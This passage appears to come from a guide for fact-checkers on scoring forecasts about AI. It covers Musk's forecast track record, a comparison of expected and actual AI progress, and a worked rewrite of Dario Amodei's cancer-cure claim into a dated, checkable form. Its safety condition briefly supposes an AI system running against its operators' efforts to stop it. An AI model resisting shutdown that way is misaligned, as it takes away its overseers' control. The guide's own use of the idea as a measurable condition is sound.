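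Seven of the remaining 43 predictions (16%) came true on time. For cars, it was two of 17. Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally picks a date he has an even chance of meeting, so he was badly overconfident by his own standard. Greenberg and Travis M. concede that journalists may report his misses more often than his successes. But to bring the rate up to 50%, they would have had to overlook 29 correct predictions and no wrong ones. They also point out that 16% could be respectable if the targets were hard enough, and that a prediction without a deadline can never be false because it might still come true.

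Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He drew on surveys, a forecasting panel and his own published numbers, and included forecasts by superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
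|---|---|---|
| Todd's, for AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters', for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most panellists', for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
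| AI researchers', for solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were nearly the only group to overestimate it, and not by much. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Some other bullish forecasts were also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

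Todd isn't a neutral scorer, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he published his own failures along with everyone else's. He also found that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So the optimists' good record covers what AI can do more than how quickly the world changes as a result. That record makes the capability behind a promised cure easier to believe in, but it gives much less support to a timetable that depends on clinical trials.

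Fact-checkers should score sceptics' forecasts too. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted AI's success with open mathematical problems, and Todd recalls that Gary Marcus dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy". After the roadshow, Marcus used nearly the same words about curing mental illness within a decade, and wrote that eradicating cancer would take longer than that. His error about mathematics doesn't make him wrong about cancer, but his cancer claim has a date, so fact-checkers can score it alongside Amodei's in 2036. Karl Lauterbach called the timetable impossible, which literally means a probability of zero, so he would get the worst possible score if the cures arrived on time.

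### Rewriting "relics of the past" as a checkable claim

Nobody can score the roadshow forecast as Amodei worded it, even in 2036, without deciding what several of its phrases meant. The table shows one way to do this for cancer.

| Part of the claim | Amodei's words | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | "Things like cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness" | Cancer, with a separate claim for each of the others |
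| Measure | "Relics of the past" | The worldwide death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, is at least 90% below its 2025 level |
| Date | "Less than a decade" | 10 November 2036, judged on the figures for that year |
| Condition | "If we do this right", elsewhere in the video | No disaster caused mainly by AI kills more than a million people, and no AI system runs for more than a week against its operators' efforts to stop it |
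| Probabilities | "I think" | One for the condition, and one for the fall in deaths if the condition holds |

A 90% fall is a generous reading of "relics", because roughly a million people would still die of cancer every year. Adjusting the death rate for age prevents an ageing population from hiding progress. Death rates would also work for heart disease, but mental illness needs a different measure, such as the number of people living with severe disorders.

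The limits in the condition are arbitrary, but they are useful because Amodei and his critics can argue about them now, before anyone knows the result. The condition has to hold until the deadline or until cancer deaths have fallen far enough, whichever comes first. Anthropic could choose one judge, its critics could choose another, and those two judges could choose a third.

With invented probabilities, the finished claim would read:

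> There is an 80% chance that the safety condition will hold. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in 2036 will be at least 90% lower than in 2025.

The chance that the condition is met and cancer deaths fall that far is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If deaths could not fall that far without the condition, a speaker with these figures should believe the conditional forecast but consider the unconditional one slightly less likely than not.

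Only Amodei can supply the real probabilities. His published estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe suggests a 75% to 90% chance that the condition will be met, but he set no date and may have had other disasters in mind. A reporter should therefore send him the draft and ask for corrections. The Journal FactCheck did something similar in 2022, when Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's deputy prime minister, claimed that his government had done "a lot more" than the British government about the cost of living. The team could assess the claim only after his office explained what he meant.

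Real headlines about the forecast went wrong in both directions. Ramesh had AI that "could help cure" diseases, which is weaker than what Amodei said, while TechSpot had him promising that AI "will eliminate" them, without the "I think". EconoTimes softened its headline too, but put a condition from his 2024 essay directly underneath, where most readers would see it. It would also be wrong to write "if AI is built safely" as though he had said so. A headline can keep the forecast and the condition apart and still include both:

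> Anthropic chief tells investors cancer will be history by 2036. In its filing, the company wrote "could", "if managed well"

One follow-up question would find out whether the condition applies and how likely he thinks it is:

> If people fail to keep AI under control, do you still expect cancer to be a relic of the past by 2036, and how likely do you think they are to fail?

A short verdict might be:

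> It is too early to rate this claim. On 10 November 2026 Dario Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past" in less than a decade. He attached no condition to that sentence, though elsewhere in the video he said "if we do this right". Anthropic has told investors that its safeguards are incomplete. Several doctors and drug developers call the timetable impossible or unlikely.

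The fact-checker can return to the claim before 2036, because a reporter can find out in late 2031 whether the necessary drugs have entered trials.

### Errors to avoid

To accuse someone of slippage, a reporter needs at least two dated quotations from that person, one making the bold promise and a later one retreating from it, and preferably a third in which the promise returns. Without a retreat on record, accusing Amodei of slippage over the roadshow forecast would be unsupported, however doubtful the forecast is.

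Reporters also have to attribute each claim to the right speaker, even when the speakers are colleagues. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, alongside Altman and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The Daily Beast quotes Altman as saying there that diseases "will be cured at an unprecedented rate", while another speaker described work on a cancer vaccine. Altman's claim is about speed and could come true even if cancer remained common. A headline such as "AI bosses promise end of cancer within a decade" would attribute Amodei's deadline and outcome to Altman.

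A hedge isn't necessarily an evasion. Greenberg and Travis M. observe that the best forecasters prefer to give a probability rather than say flatly that something will happen. A scientist who puts the chance of a cure at 30%, and repeats the figure when a hostile interviewer asks, is consistent and tells the audience more than a confident "will" would. Reporters have better reason for suspicion when a speaker drops the hedge for investors and restores it for critics, and they can show the change by quoting both statements.
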